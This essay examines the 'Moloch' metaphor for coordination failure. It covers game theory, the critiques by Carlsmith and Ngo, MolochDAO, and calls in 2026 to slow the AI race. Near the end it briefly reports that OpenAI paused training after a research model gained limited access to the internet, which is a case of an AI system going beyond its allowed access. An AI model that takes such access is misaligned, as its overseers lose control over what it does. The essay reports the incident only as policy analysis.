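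"The only way" doesn't follow from the game theory either. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave outsiders a reason to join, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. Good substitutes were available, so this was easier than most such problems, but countries still dealt with a worldwide problem without putting anyone in charge of the world. Alexander himself lists guilds, friendships and traditions among the institutions that keep people out of traps.

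Installing a Gardener is also a gamble. If a world without one has a 30% chance of keeping most of what people value, installing one makes sense only if it has more than a 30% chance of sharing their values. If the traps were certain to destroy everything, even a 1% chance would be worth taking. Alexander gives no odds, but talk of rulers who want us dead makes the worst outcome feel close to certain, because an enemy who fails once will try again. He also wants the Gardener's power to be permanent, which would prevent anyone from correcting a bad choice.

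Scott Alexander's metaphors of killing a god and tending a garden differ on whether the work is ever finished. Coordination is more like the garden, because whatever enforces it has to stay in place. A mob boss who punishes informers can keep two prisoners from betraying each other, but if he retires, the next two will do so.

### Distrust and control

The fullest criticism of this way of thinking comes from "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", a 2024 essay series (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as people). Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of atheist. A shallow atheist doesn't believe in a good and all-powerful God, while a deep atheist fundamentally mistrusts nature and refuses to assume that traditions, teachers or intelligence itself will turn out well. His model of a deep atheist is Yudkowsky, and he quotes a verse in which Yudkowsky says that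 a rescuer has no rescuer and "only nothingness above".

If nobody is looking after people, they have to look after themselves. Carlsmith thinks this easily becomes a wish to control everything that might hurt them. He calls fear of Moloch an additional depth of atheism, because it extends mistrust to markets and to any order that nobody planned. Alexander had called the choice between tyranny and traps a hard problem, but Carlsmith notes that Alexander seems to have chosen by the end of the essay. Carlsmith concludes that Alexander is willing to risk a ruler like Stalin, "at least substantially".

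Carlsmith finds the same willingness in Yudkowsky, who has argued that saving humanity requires a "pivotal act", a use of AI that stops everyone else from building AI that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that such systems run on. He says he doesn't advocate this and means it only to show roughly how much power is necessary. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

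Carlsmith points out that people have plenty of experience with attempts at control that went wrong, such as trying to fix their partners, plan whole economies or adjust ecosystems. They have also learned to be wary of anyone who seeks great power, and have developed traditions of individual rights and of checks and balances. He worries that people who picture the future as a contest between agents with different goals will find these lessons hard to see. In that picture, capable agents naturally want to rule the universe. People who call an AI voracious for wanting this can then find that they are voracious too, and that they object only to the AI's purpose in ruling.

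Carlsmith shares much of the underlying worry, and he doesn't try to settle how much control any particular danger would justify. He thinks Alexander's story depends on facts that nobody has established, such as how much of a handicap goodness is and how well very intelligent agents would coordinate without a ruler.

Distrusting every product of competition doesn't logically lead to supporting a Gardener, because competing companies or governments would probably build the Gardener too. In a discussion of Land, a LessWrong reader remarked that people can easily miss Moloch in their own designs while noticing him in a neighbour's.

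Another reader of Carlsmith's account of deep atheism objected to the idea of mistrusting nature. "Trust and distrust are social emotions", this reader wrote, so anyone who feels either towards nature is treating it as a person. In this reader's view, a deep atheist is therefore closer to a believer than a shallow atheist is, and has sometimes only exchanged a kind god for a cruel one. A thorough atheist would stop attributing thoughts and desires to nature, and then to governments, corporations, ideas and AI.

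This is a good objection to talk of rulers who want us dead, but it doesn't apply to every use of "distrust". A skater who distrusts the ice on a pond thinks it might break, so she drills a hole to measure its thickness and skates if it is thick enough. She would be treating the ice as a person if she expected it to wait until she reached the middle before breaking. Carlsmith allows for the skater's kind of distrust. He says that people who want to see the world accurately can trust parents, institutions or natural processes when the evidence is good. He also passes on Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance has downsides, which the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify.

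### The god on our side

Alexander's candidate to fight Moloch is Elua, a god from Jacqueline Carey's Kushiel novels. Elua is the god of flowers, free love and "all soft and fragile things", and Alexander also makes him the god of art, science, philosophy and civilization. The other gods think he is a weakling, but his enemies keep meeting with unfortunate accidents. He has survived, although "No one knows exactly how", and Alexander says he needs our help.

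Carlsmith finds this odd because, if goodness is only one of many goals an agent might have, it is unclear why it should have any advantage over making paperclips. Elua's luck suggests that something in the world favours goodness, but Alexander had spent most of the essay warning readers not to count on that.

Part of the answer may be that decent behaviour often helps people to compete. Suppose there are many robbers like the two in the earlier example, and they can choose their partners. Let *a* be the chance that a robber who stays silent has a silent partner, and let *b* be the chance that a traitor has one. With the usual sentences, the silent robber can expect to serve 3 − 2*a* years and the traitor 2 − 2*b*, so silence is better whenever *a* − *b* is more than a half. If silent robbers find silent partners 90% of the time and traitors find them 20% of the time, the silent ones serve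 an average of 1.2 years and the traitors 1.6.

Each robber would still gain by betraying his partner. But if newcomers copy whoever serves less time, silence will spread as long as the silent robbers keep finding each other. They need some way to recognise a traitor, such as gossip, but not a ruler. People who cooperate well with each other can also use that ability against everyone else, as the robbers do against banks.

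"The Goddess of Everything Else", a story Alexander wrote in 2015, is about this kind of success. The Goddess of Cancer creates life and orders it to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, shows the first single-celled creatures a vision of flowers, birds and dolphins. They long for it but answer that they can only do what their maker built them to do. The rival then shows them that joining together would let them multiply more without disobeying their maker, and so cells become bodies. When the bodies fight each other, she returns to show them how to cooperate on a larger scale.

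This goddess works through competition, whereas Moloch's killer has to overpower it. Her method resembles evolution, in which genes that make a body's cells work together tend to spread. Cancer, which Alexander had listed among Moloch's traps, occurs when some of the cells stop cooperating. Someone who had this goddess in mind would look for arrangements in which cooperators do better than cheats and try to help those arrangements grow. But personifying the process as a goddess adds the false belief that somebody kind is guiding it. Slave-making ants, for example, also cooperate superbly, but they do it to raid other nests.

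At the end of the story, she tells people that their nature no longer drives them to multiply, conquer and kill, and that they are free to do everything else. Her earlier gifts spread because they helped those who had them to multiply, but this one can't spread that way. People who stopped competing while others carried on would be like the rats who kept making art. They would be safe only if everyone else stopped too or something prevented the others from exploiting them.

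## Mot, a second god invented to test the first

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a dialogue called "Meditations on Mot", which tests the idea of Moloch by comparing him with another god. Carl offers to tell his friend Allen about the ancient Canaanite god behind nearly all our suffering. When Carl starts to say the name, Allen, who has read Scott Alexander's essay, finishes it as "Moloch", but Carl meant Mot, the Canaanite god of death and drought.

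Carl's Mot stands for the lack of technology, such as the lack of a cure for a disease or the lack of mile-high skyscrapers. Allen would like the skyscrapers too, but he finds it odd to blame a god for their absence, because people start out with no technology and getting any is hard work. If an agency really is stifling research, Allen would rather call the problem "overregulation" than Mot. Carl agrees with all of this and asks why it doesn't apply equally to Moloch.

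Allen tries several times to distinguish Moloch from Mot. He says that when people are stuck in a situation nobody wants, something has obviously gone wrong. Carl answers that missing technology can be just as obvious, since people hauled loads for thousands of years without wheels, and the Romans built toy steam engines but had no industrial revolution. Allen suggests that Moloch is also a state of mind, which people channel when they only pretend to cooperate. Carl replies that people who mock anyone trying something new are channelling Mot.

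Finally, Allen admits that perfect coordination just feels closer than perfect technology, because people could agree to it. Carl thinks the last few centuries suggest the opposite, since new technology has kept arriving while competent government and social trust are hard to improve and easy to lose. He calls "we could just agree" an appeal to magic. One of Ngo's readers compared the argument to saying that energy is no problem because we could just fuse hydrogen into helium.

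Carl blames the illusion on Alexander's picture of a garden with a single gardener, which makes coordination look like a matter of putting someone in charge. He thinks it is more like science, because people have to discover new forms of it. Free speech once struck most people as absurd, and Carl considers the limited liability company as important as the steam engine in spreading prosperity. He also compares coordination to engineering, because an agreement that looks simple on paper can take years of building trust, setting standards and fixing whatever breaks. He compares it to computer security as well, because people hijack its tools, as with fascism, which takes its name from a bundle of sticks that are stronger together.

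### An enemy nobody can hit

Carl does give Moloch some credit, using a distinction that Alexander drew in 2018. Conflict theorists blame social problems on enemies and see politics as a war. Mistake theorists blame them on errors and hard problems, and see politics as a debate among doctors over a diagnosis.

In Alexander's example of the polluted lake, a pure conflict theorist would blame Steve, the first fish farmer to switch off his filter. Blaming Moloch instead is an improvement, because Steve did what any of his neighbours would have done. But it still gives people an enemy to find and kill, and Carl thinks this leads them to look for a single, simple solution. A mistake theorist would ask how large the fine should be, who will inspect the filters and who will pay the inspector.

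Allen objects that anger gets things done. Carl agrees that Moloch can stay as a rallying cry, but wants to drop him "as a causal node in our ontologies", meaning that people should stop citing him to explain why the world is the way it is.

Carl is also suspicious of the term "coordination failure", because it suggests a sharp line between enough coordination and too little. He compares it to calling every car that can't exceed 80 miles an hour a technology failure. The lake example supports his point. Pollution there counts as a coordination failure only if every farm earns less than the $700 a month it would earn with all the filters on. With 300 filters off, the polluting farms also earn $700, so they have no reason to agree to turn theirs on. With 301 off, they earn $699 and the lake becomes a coordination failure, though total profit has fallen only from $490,000 to $489,300. The term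 is still useful for identifying who would accept a deal, but it is a poor measure of how bad the outcome is.

Coordination differs from technology in one important way. Nobody gains by un-inventing the wheel, but once all the filters on the lake are running, each farmer can gain $299 a month by turning his off. The farmers started without coordination, as Carl says, but their own interests also lead them back to that state. Mot predicts only that people will lack what nobody has invented, while the idea behind Moloch predicts that an agreement will decay unless something outweighs the gain from cheating. Carl partly concedes this when he brings up security, a field that exists because somebody usually is trying to break in.

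One of Ngo's readers pointed out that the dialogue uses "technology" for wheels and vaccines when it praises technical progress, but later stretches the word to cover constitutions and companies. The reader accepted that coordination failures are failures of a kind of technology, but thought they deserved separate treatment because they tend to contribute to failures of other technologies. How people coordinate affects which technologies they build, and whether anyone funds voting reform as generously as nuclear fusion.

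This is a good reason to care about coordination, though the influence also goes the other way. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their missiles partly because each could count the other's silos by satellite.

The same reader objected to Carl's defence of Las Vegas, which Alexander had treated as a temple to Moloch. Carl sees the city as a marvel of coordination, where thousands of employees work harder than they need to and casinos pass up countless ways to fleece drunk tourists. The reader replied that people can coordinate without achieving anything they ought to want. In the Stanford prison experiment, for example, people coordinated very effectively through their roles as guards and prisoners.

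Another reader asked whether anyone really treats Moloch as a cause. People may only be using the name as shorthand for a competitive process they haven't examined closely, though that could still do harm if the name makes them feel they have. A third reader wanted to split Mot into smaller gods so that people could celebrate killing each one. The god who kept humans from flying would already be dead, as would Sopona, the god of smallpox. The suggestion would work even better for Moloch, because people can tell when a particular fishery has recovered, but no one knows what defeating Moloch entirely would look like.

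### Robbers choose and rats don't

The essay *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* answers Ngo by narrowing what the name "Moloch" covers. It grants that no single model fits all fourteen of Alexander's traps. But Alexander's summary of them describes contests in which those who refuse to sacrifice something "die out", whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, a robber who stays silent while his partner talks gets a longer sentence but isn't eliminated.

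The essay therefore turns to evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. Imagine a very large population in which everyone is either a cooperator or a defector for life. They meet in random pairs, play the prisoner's dilemma once, and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Let *x* be the share of cooperators, and let T, R, P and S be the usual payoffs for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker. The standard equation for such populations, the replicator equation, then gives

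d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)[(T − R)*x* + (P − S)(1 − *x*)]

Since T is greater than R and P is greater than S, the bracket is always positive, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero from any starting point below 100%. At 100%, it stays constant until a defector appears.

If each robber's payoff in the game is three minus the years served, then T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the bracket equals 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

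| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.98 | 2.98 | 1.99 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 9.2 | 1% | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Defectors are always one point ahead of cooperators, even as their spread halves the average. Nobody in the model decides anything.

This fits Alexander's rats, who stop making art because the artists leave fewer young, and it answers the complaint that nothing unites his examples. But the essay also suggests that a force causes the decline of cooperators as literally as gravity makes things fall, which is too strong, because the decline depends on assuming that players are paired at random. If cooperators can find each other often enough, as the silent robbers did by avoiding known traitors, they spread instead. A commenter pointed out that cooperation can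 also survive when players meet repeatedly and their strategies mutate. The essay's author agreed and added that it matters who lives near whom. Changing who deals with whom could therefore be a first step toward stopping the decline.

The essay also matches both of Alexander's nightmare endings to the state in which everyone defects. This is reasonable for the copied minds that compete until they have edited out everything that doesn't help them compete, but not for the superintelligence that turns the universe into paperclips, because it would have no rivals left and selection would have nothing to act on.

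Separating choice from selection makes it easier to see which remedies could work. Here are five of Alexander's traps:

| Trap | What drives it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each robber's choice | A penalty for betrayal, or a binding agreement |
| Dollar auction | Bidders who don't foresee the bidding war | An explanation before the first bid |
| Rats | Selection among families | A limit on births that every family has to obey |
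| Sweatshops | Owners' choices, and a market that removes costly firms | A wage law that covers all the rivals |
| Cancer | Selection among cells | Removing or killing the cells that multiply |

Explaining the trap can save someone a lot of money at a dollar auction, but it would do little for the rats. Suppose 9,999 out of 10,000 rats understand the trap and vow to go on making art, but one doesn't. If its line leaves 2% more surviving young per generation, its descendants will make up half the population after about 465 generations. With people, persuading 9,999 out of 10,000 would usually be enough, because they could make the last one comply. The rats would also need some way to enforce the vow, and the rats enforcing it would have to avoid being outbred too.

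*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, objects that cancer doesn't belong on the list. It argues that cells don't have incentives, and that a cell that understood its position would cooperate, because it dies when the body does. That holds for cells that choose, but selection doesn't depend on later consequences, and a line of mutant cells can spread for years before it kills anyone. So the objection counts against using Moloch to personify bad choices, but not against using him to personify selection.

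Sweatshops are harder to classify. A market does drive out firms whose costs are too high, but the people who run those firms, unlike cells, can foresee this and negotiate. The Nintil reply gives the example of PayPal and Elon Musk's company X.com. Many PayPal employees were working hundred-hour weeks to beat X.com until the two companies negotiated a merger in March 2000. Such agreements may sometimes be bad for customers, since two firms that stop competing can also raise their prices.

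### Why so much is left

If the traps are as strong as Alexander suggests, it is puzzling that so much worth having still exists. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the list of traps and notes how each has stopped short of the worst outcome. Most employers pay more than the legal minimum. Most countries keep military spending to a reasonable share of the economy, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Local governments pass rules that businesses hate. Scientists who use sloppy statistics now have colleagues who try to replicate their results. Most people die of something other than cancer. On Congress he concedes "Can't win them all", but adds that he has seen and imagined much worse legislatures.

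Some of these examples are better evidence than others. Zvi says dollar auctions aren't all over the internet, but Swoopo, a site that charged people for every bid even if they lost, lasted for years before it closed in 2011.

He thinks gloomy readers of Alexander are assuming something close to perfect competition, a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, complete information and no transport costs. In such a market the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a seller who spends anything on kindness goes out of business. Real markets rarely look like this, so firms usually have some slack.

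The survival so far of art and other good things is good evidence against a fast trap but almost none against a slow one. Rival firms can copy each other within months, so if decent wages were fatal to a business, they should have disappeared long ago. Selection among families is far slower. A trait that starts with one person in 10,000 and gives a 0.1% advantage per generation would take about 9,200 generations, or roughly 230,000 years, to reach half the population. People have been farming for around 12,000 years. The evolutionary essay argues that critics who cite all the cooperation around us also have to show that it doesn't depend on a temporary glut of resources, such as fossil fuels. Zvi himself doesn't expect these defences to hold against artificial general intelligence.

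In the same essay, Zvi says that Moloch has an army. Its soldiers are people who treat caring about things of value as a sin and indifference as a virtue, and who help others like them into power. Zvi thinks this is how Moloch usually wins locally. People give up what they value so that others will see them do it, even though it hardly ever makes them more efficient. He admits that he hasn't yet justified this and asks readers not to object on those grounds. Some workplaces may well be like this, but Moloch was supposed to stop people from blaming each other, and once he has soldiers, people can do so again by accusing each other of serving him. Carl's warning about conflict theory seems well founded here.

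*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* credits human decency for the survival of good things. The 5% altruism it assumes isn't enough to make a farmer on the lake leave his filter on when nobody is watching, but it makes him much more willing to help set up a rule. Suppose his support has a one in a thousand chance of deciding whether the lake gets an enforceable pact, which would raise every farm's profit from nothing to $700 a month. To a purely selfish farmer, that chance is worth 70 cents a month. If he counts each dollar earned by the other 999 farmers as 5 cents of his own, it is worth about $35.70.

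This calculation helps only where people make choices. Among the rats, a little concern for others also uses up resources, so families that have it leave fewer offspring unless they are kind mainly to other kind rats.

### A fund to slay the demon

A fund called MolochDAO had already tried something like Ngo's suggestion that Moloch should survive as a rallying cry. It was set up around Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep in step) with its own currency, ether. Many companies that build on Ethereum need the same underlying software, but each has a reason to let someone else pay for it. MolochDAO is meant to get around this problem. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, holds its money and its voting rules in programs on a blockchain. MolochDAO's documentation names Alexander's essay as an inspiration.

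According to MolochDAO's annual report (2022), the fund began in February 2019, when Ameen Soleimani went round a conference in Denver asking people for 100 ether each, then worth about $11,500. The first members included two of Ethereum's founders, Vitalik Buterin and Joe Lubin. Hackers had robbed an earlier, more complex fund in 2016, so Soleimani wanted this one to use as little code as possible.

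Contributors received shares, which they could vote with but not sell. An existing member had to propose each newcomer and put down a refundable deposit of 10 ether. Members then had seven days to vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast was enough. Grants worked the same way, except that the applicant promised work instead of money and could later cash in the new shares. For seven days after each vote, anyone who hadn't voted yes could "ragequit", giving up their shares and leaving with a proportional part of the money. Those who had voted for a successful proposal had to stay until it took effect.

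This protects a minority from theft. If a majority voted itself a huge number of new shares, everyone else could withdraw their money before the shares were issued. It also discourages divisive grants. In MolochDAO's own example, 100 shares represent $100 million, and a proposal would create one more share. If everybody stays, each existing share loses about $9,900 in value. If the owners of half the shares leave first, each remaining share loses about $19,600.

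However, the software is free for anyone to use, so a member could vote against a grant, hope it passes, leave with his money and still benefit. Outsiders can benefit without joining at all. The exit rule means that members don't have to trust the majority, which is useful, but the fund still has to find people who will pay for things their competitors get for nothing. According to the fund's welcome page, members "reject any intention for investment return", which sounds more like the Nintil blogger's modest altruism than a change in anyone's incentives.

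The Block's *The never ending conversation* (2019), a column by a litigator, criticized the fund on other grounds. Members had votes in proportion to their money, which put the largest investors in charge, and the litigator asked how this was "a novel solution to anything". The litigator liked ragequitting but thought it would hamstring the organization, since members could withdraw much of its capital at any time. The fund also had no legal form, so a court might treat it as a partnership and hold any one member liable for the whole group's debts. The limited liability company, which Carl ranks with the steam engine, exists to prevent this.

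The Block quotes the founding paper of MolochDAO as calling the fund's name "an ironic joke" about the possible futility of trying to solve coordination problems. Some later uses of the name were serious. MolochDAO's welcome page tells new members that the demon "prevents collective action" and that the fund will slay him. Bankless, a publication for Ethereum enthusiasts, declared that Ethereum's one goal above all others was to slay Moloch. Ngo proposed keeping the rallying cry and dropping the causal claim, but this seems difficult, because people who want others to attack a demon naturally say what the demon has done.

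Others at the fund were more careful. MolochDAO's *Whitepaper Postscript* warns against "totalizing/totalitarian abstractions" and raises the concern that a group trying to end a destructive race has to win it first.

Early grants did pay for shared software, including Lighthouse and Lodestar, two programs that run Ethereum's newer network, and Tornado Cash, a tool for making payments private. Some people outside the fund would not have called Tornado Cash a public good. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered money through it, and lifted the sanctions in 2025. In 2021 the largest grant, $135,000, went to the Ethereum Cat Herders, who manage the process for proposing changes to Ethereum.

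| Year | Grants | Average grant | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | $8,800 | $273,000 |
| 2020 | 21 | $17,390 | $365,000 |
| 2021 | 15 | $49,615 | $744,000 |

The rising totals are little evidence of the rallying cry's power. Ether cost about $115 when the fund started and averaged $2,775 in 2021, so the original contributions had become worth about twenty-four times as much without anyone giving more. No one can tell how much Soleimani would have raised under a duller name if Buterin and Lubin had still joined in.

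After the first year, enthusiasm faded. MolochDAO says that it was fairly dormant in 2020 and that many people assumed it was dead. A member called Stellar Magnet then got a grant to set up a team to run things, called ReallyBoringGuild. The team organized two rounds of grants in 2021, published a handbook, consulted the members and moved about $6 million to a newer version of the software. It also had to fix the deposit for proposing a new member. The founders had set the deposit at 10 ether to discourage spam, when that was worth a little over $1,000, but at the average price for 2021 it was worth nearly $28,000.

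## Moloch as a name for the AI race

MolochDAO used the demon's name to raise money for software. By 2023, others were using it to explain why companies kept racing to build AI that some of their own leaders thought could cause human extinction.

In March 2023, Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who explains game theory in videos and podcasts, discussed the meaning of "Moloch" and the acceleration of AI in a podcast episode, Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). She gave a fuller account to the interviewer Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). She said that Google DeepMind was once alone in the race to build artificial general intelligence, until OpenAI, Anthropic and then Meta joined, and that each new competitor pushed the others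 to put more into progress and less into safety. She saw the same pressure on cattle farmers at the edge of the Amazon, who don't want the whole forest gone but expect the farmer down the road to clear it if they don't.

The physicist Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, used the figure in a similar way. *How to kill Moloch* (Waite, 2023), an article in the magazine Dazed, reports that Tegmark suggested Moloch had already set the social media companies against each other. A company that refused to make its algorithms more exploitative would lose revenue and eventually disappear. Tegmark was also a driving force behind an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. The AI companies didn't pause. Waite explains that if one slows down, another overtakes it.

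### Does this Moloch want anything?

The Dazed headline calls Moloch "the demon driving humanity to the brink of extinction", and the line beneath refers to an "ancient, malevolent god". A malevolent god wishes people harm, but the article itself blames bad incentives and quotes Boeree's definition of Moloch, "the demon of competition gone wrong".

Boeree's example is a concert where everyone has a seat with a fair view. A few people near the front stand up to see slightly better, so everyone behind them has to stand too. Soon the whole audience is standing and nobody sees any better than before. This can happen without a demon, and Boeree blames "the crappy design of the stadium". But Waite then writes that Moloch designed the game and wrote its rules.

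Boeree wants Moloch to be both an explanation and an enemy. She told Greenberg that it is useful "to have a bad guy with a name and a face", like the last opponent in a video game. Greenberg liked this because people find it easier to rally against an enemy than to care about an abstract problem. Later in the conversation, they agreed that the process doesn't require malice, and that a serial killer who enjoys hurting people would not be an example of it. People who saw only the Dazed headline got the villain without that correction.

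Moloch has since appeared in a short film on the AI race, the subject of Future of Life Institute's *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode of 29 September 2026 with Tom Cozens. A writer can simply call Moloch a set of incentives, but a film-maker who wants to show him has to give him some appearance, which makes it harder to avoid the question of whether he has a will.

A film about a race doesn't need Moloch either. Waite recalls *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched in 1983. It frightened people by showing what the weapons would do to a town. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that reduced both sides' arsenals. It is hard to say how much the film contributed, since the treaty came four years later and the Soviet leadership had changed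 in between.

Some writers choose a Moloch who has a will. *El pacto de Moloch* (Arjona, 2026) takes its Moloch from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which the fallen angels meet in hell to discuss what to do next. Moloch argues for open war on an all-powerful enemy because he would rather cease to exist than be less than he was. Arjona compares him to anyone who accelerates while knowing there is a wall ahead.

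This portrays a reckless executive vividly but is a poor picture of a coordination failure. Milton's demons are in one room and could agree to stop, though none of them proposes it. Satan devised the plan they adopt and has an ally present it. Arjona explains the AI race by saying that its builders can't slow down alone, but that isn't why the demons continue.

### Explaining the race or excusing the racers

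Boeree and Waite use the name to shift attention from people to incentives. This could make agreement easier, because rival executives can discuss a shared problem without any of them having to admit causing it. Waite says that no one engineer or chief executive is solely responsible, even if people might enjoy blaming Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

Blaming Moloch can also excuse the people who contribute to the problem. In a version of *Who is Moloch?* from November 2026, Brown draws the travellers at the baggage conveyor as lizards. A few of them crowd forward, and one explains that it is only taking a bit more space. Brown then asks who is to blame and answers "Moloch," which excuses the lizards that crowded forward.

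Critics of the AI companies object to excusing their leaders in this way, whether or not the excuse mentions Moloch. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Kampmark (2026), in *Counterfeit righteousness*, asks why people who warn that superintelligence could escape control set out to develop it.

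In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts competition as an explanation for the AI race but not as an excuse. He agrees ("Yes, absolutely") that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and calls the present contest between a handful of unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulations shape what the market rewards, and he doesn't want the companies to regulate themselves.

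Incentives explain why most people in a given position would act in a certain way, but whether that excuses them depends on what else they could have done. At Boeree's concert, the people at the back had to stand or see nothing, while those near the front stood for a slightly better view. Boeree made a similar distinction when she told Greenberg that the process often needs a small group of people self-interested enough to start it.

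Her short history of the AI race also describes choices, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could each have stayed out. "If we don't do it, someone else will" is a weak excuse for the second company to enter, because there would have been no race without that company, but a better one for the tenth, whose absence would hardly slow the other nine.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies would compete on safety. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was putting more weight on choice, writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. He rejects the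 idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

If that is right, nobody can excuse their decisions by blaming the race. Amodei has to defend entering the race by arguing that things went better with Anthropic in it, and people can dispute that by looking at what the company did.

### The calls to slow down

In 2026, staff and leaders at the AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

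On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories.

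The statement is one sentence long, which leaves little room for accusing anyone. This is some evidence for Boeree's side, since people from competing firms could all sign it without blaming their employers or each other. But it is evidence for talking about tools and incentives, which doesn't require personifying the problem as a demon. In September, Amodei described the problem as a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and Karpf immediately agreed with that description, though he doesn't want to trust Amodei with pacing the industry.

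The signatories also committed to little. In its endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI says only that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world has to pace it. Mowshowitz argues that the groundwork has to be laid before then, because pacing takes cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments, and it will be too late to arrange this once the need is obvious.

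Amodei went further in September, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. As Kampmark summarises his proposals, outside evaluators would work inside the companies to check that they kept their commitments. Democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits, and would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments where they could verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but President Trump did not. The Moderate Voice's *AI builders say slow down. The president says go faster* sums up his answer as "hell, no."

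In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public.

Others share Sacks's suspicion. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the American giants fear their competition, and would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Being ahead gave the company an obvious reason to propose a slowdown.

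This suspicion points to a gap in the idea of a coordination failure, which is defined only by the participants' preferences. Two grocers in a price war would both welcome a truce, but their customers would not. Even if AI companies are in a race that they would all like to end, ending it might not be good for everyone else. That depends on whether the race mainly gives the public cheaper and better products or mainly exposes it to danger, which game theory can't settle.

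A law that slows AI might benefit Anthropic and still prevent a disaster, so the companies' motives don't settle the question. A better test of the charge of regulatory capture is whether the rules would bind the companies that proposed them, and whether a small newcomer could afford to comply. Without such a test, suspicion spreads easily. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Amodei's essay appeared a few days later. Kampmark suggests that the two were part of a coordinated campaign, but he offers little evidence beyond the timing.

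### What an eleven-day pause shows

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had no agreement that its rivals would stop too. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

The pause refutes the claim that "nobody can stop alone" if the claim means that competition leaves a company no choice at all. In the dispute over excuses, this means that an executive can't truthfully say that stopping for a week or two is impossible.

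More often, people mean that a company that stops will fall behind until it has to resume or go out of business. An eleven-day pause is too short to test that. Suppose two companies are level and customers leave only when one falls three months behind. Either could then take eight eleven-day pauses and keep its customers, but a six-month pause might ruin it.

People may also mean that one company can't end the race by leaving it. The pause isn't evidence against this either, because everyone else was free to keep training.

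OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop. In Scott Alexander's example of a polluted lake, a farmer would run a filter that cost 50 cents even without a pact, because his waste does a dollar's worth of damage to his own fish. Similarly, a company whose model has reached the internet may avoid lawsuits and embarrassment by stopping to fix the problem. Such a pause is weak evidence of whether the company would hold back when the benefits went mostly to other people. OpenAI had already paused in August, Arjona notes, and by early September it had unveiled a better model.

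A long pause that rivals could verify would be more informative, because it would show whether they also stopped or used the time to get ahead.

### Prisoners and stag hunters

The right remedy depends on which game the companies are playing. Boeree calls Moloch a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and the Axios headline makes the same comparison. But a race can also be a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them could catch a passing hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to chase hares does better to chase one too.

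Here are possible payoffs for a company that has one rival:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: company holds back | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: company races | 3 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: company races | 2 | 1 |

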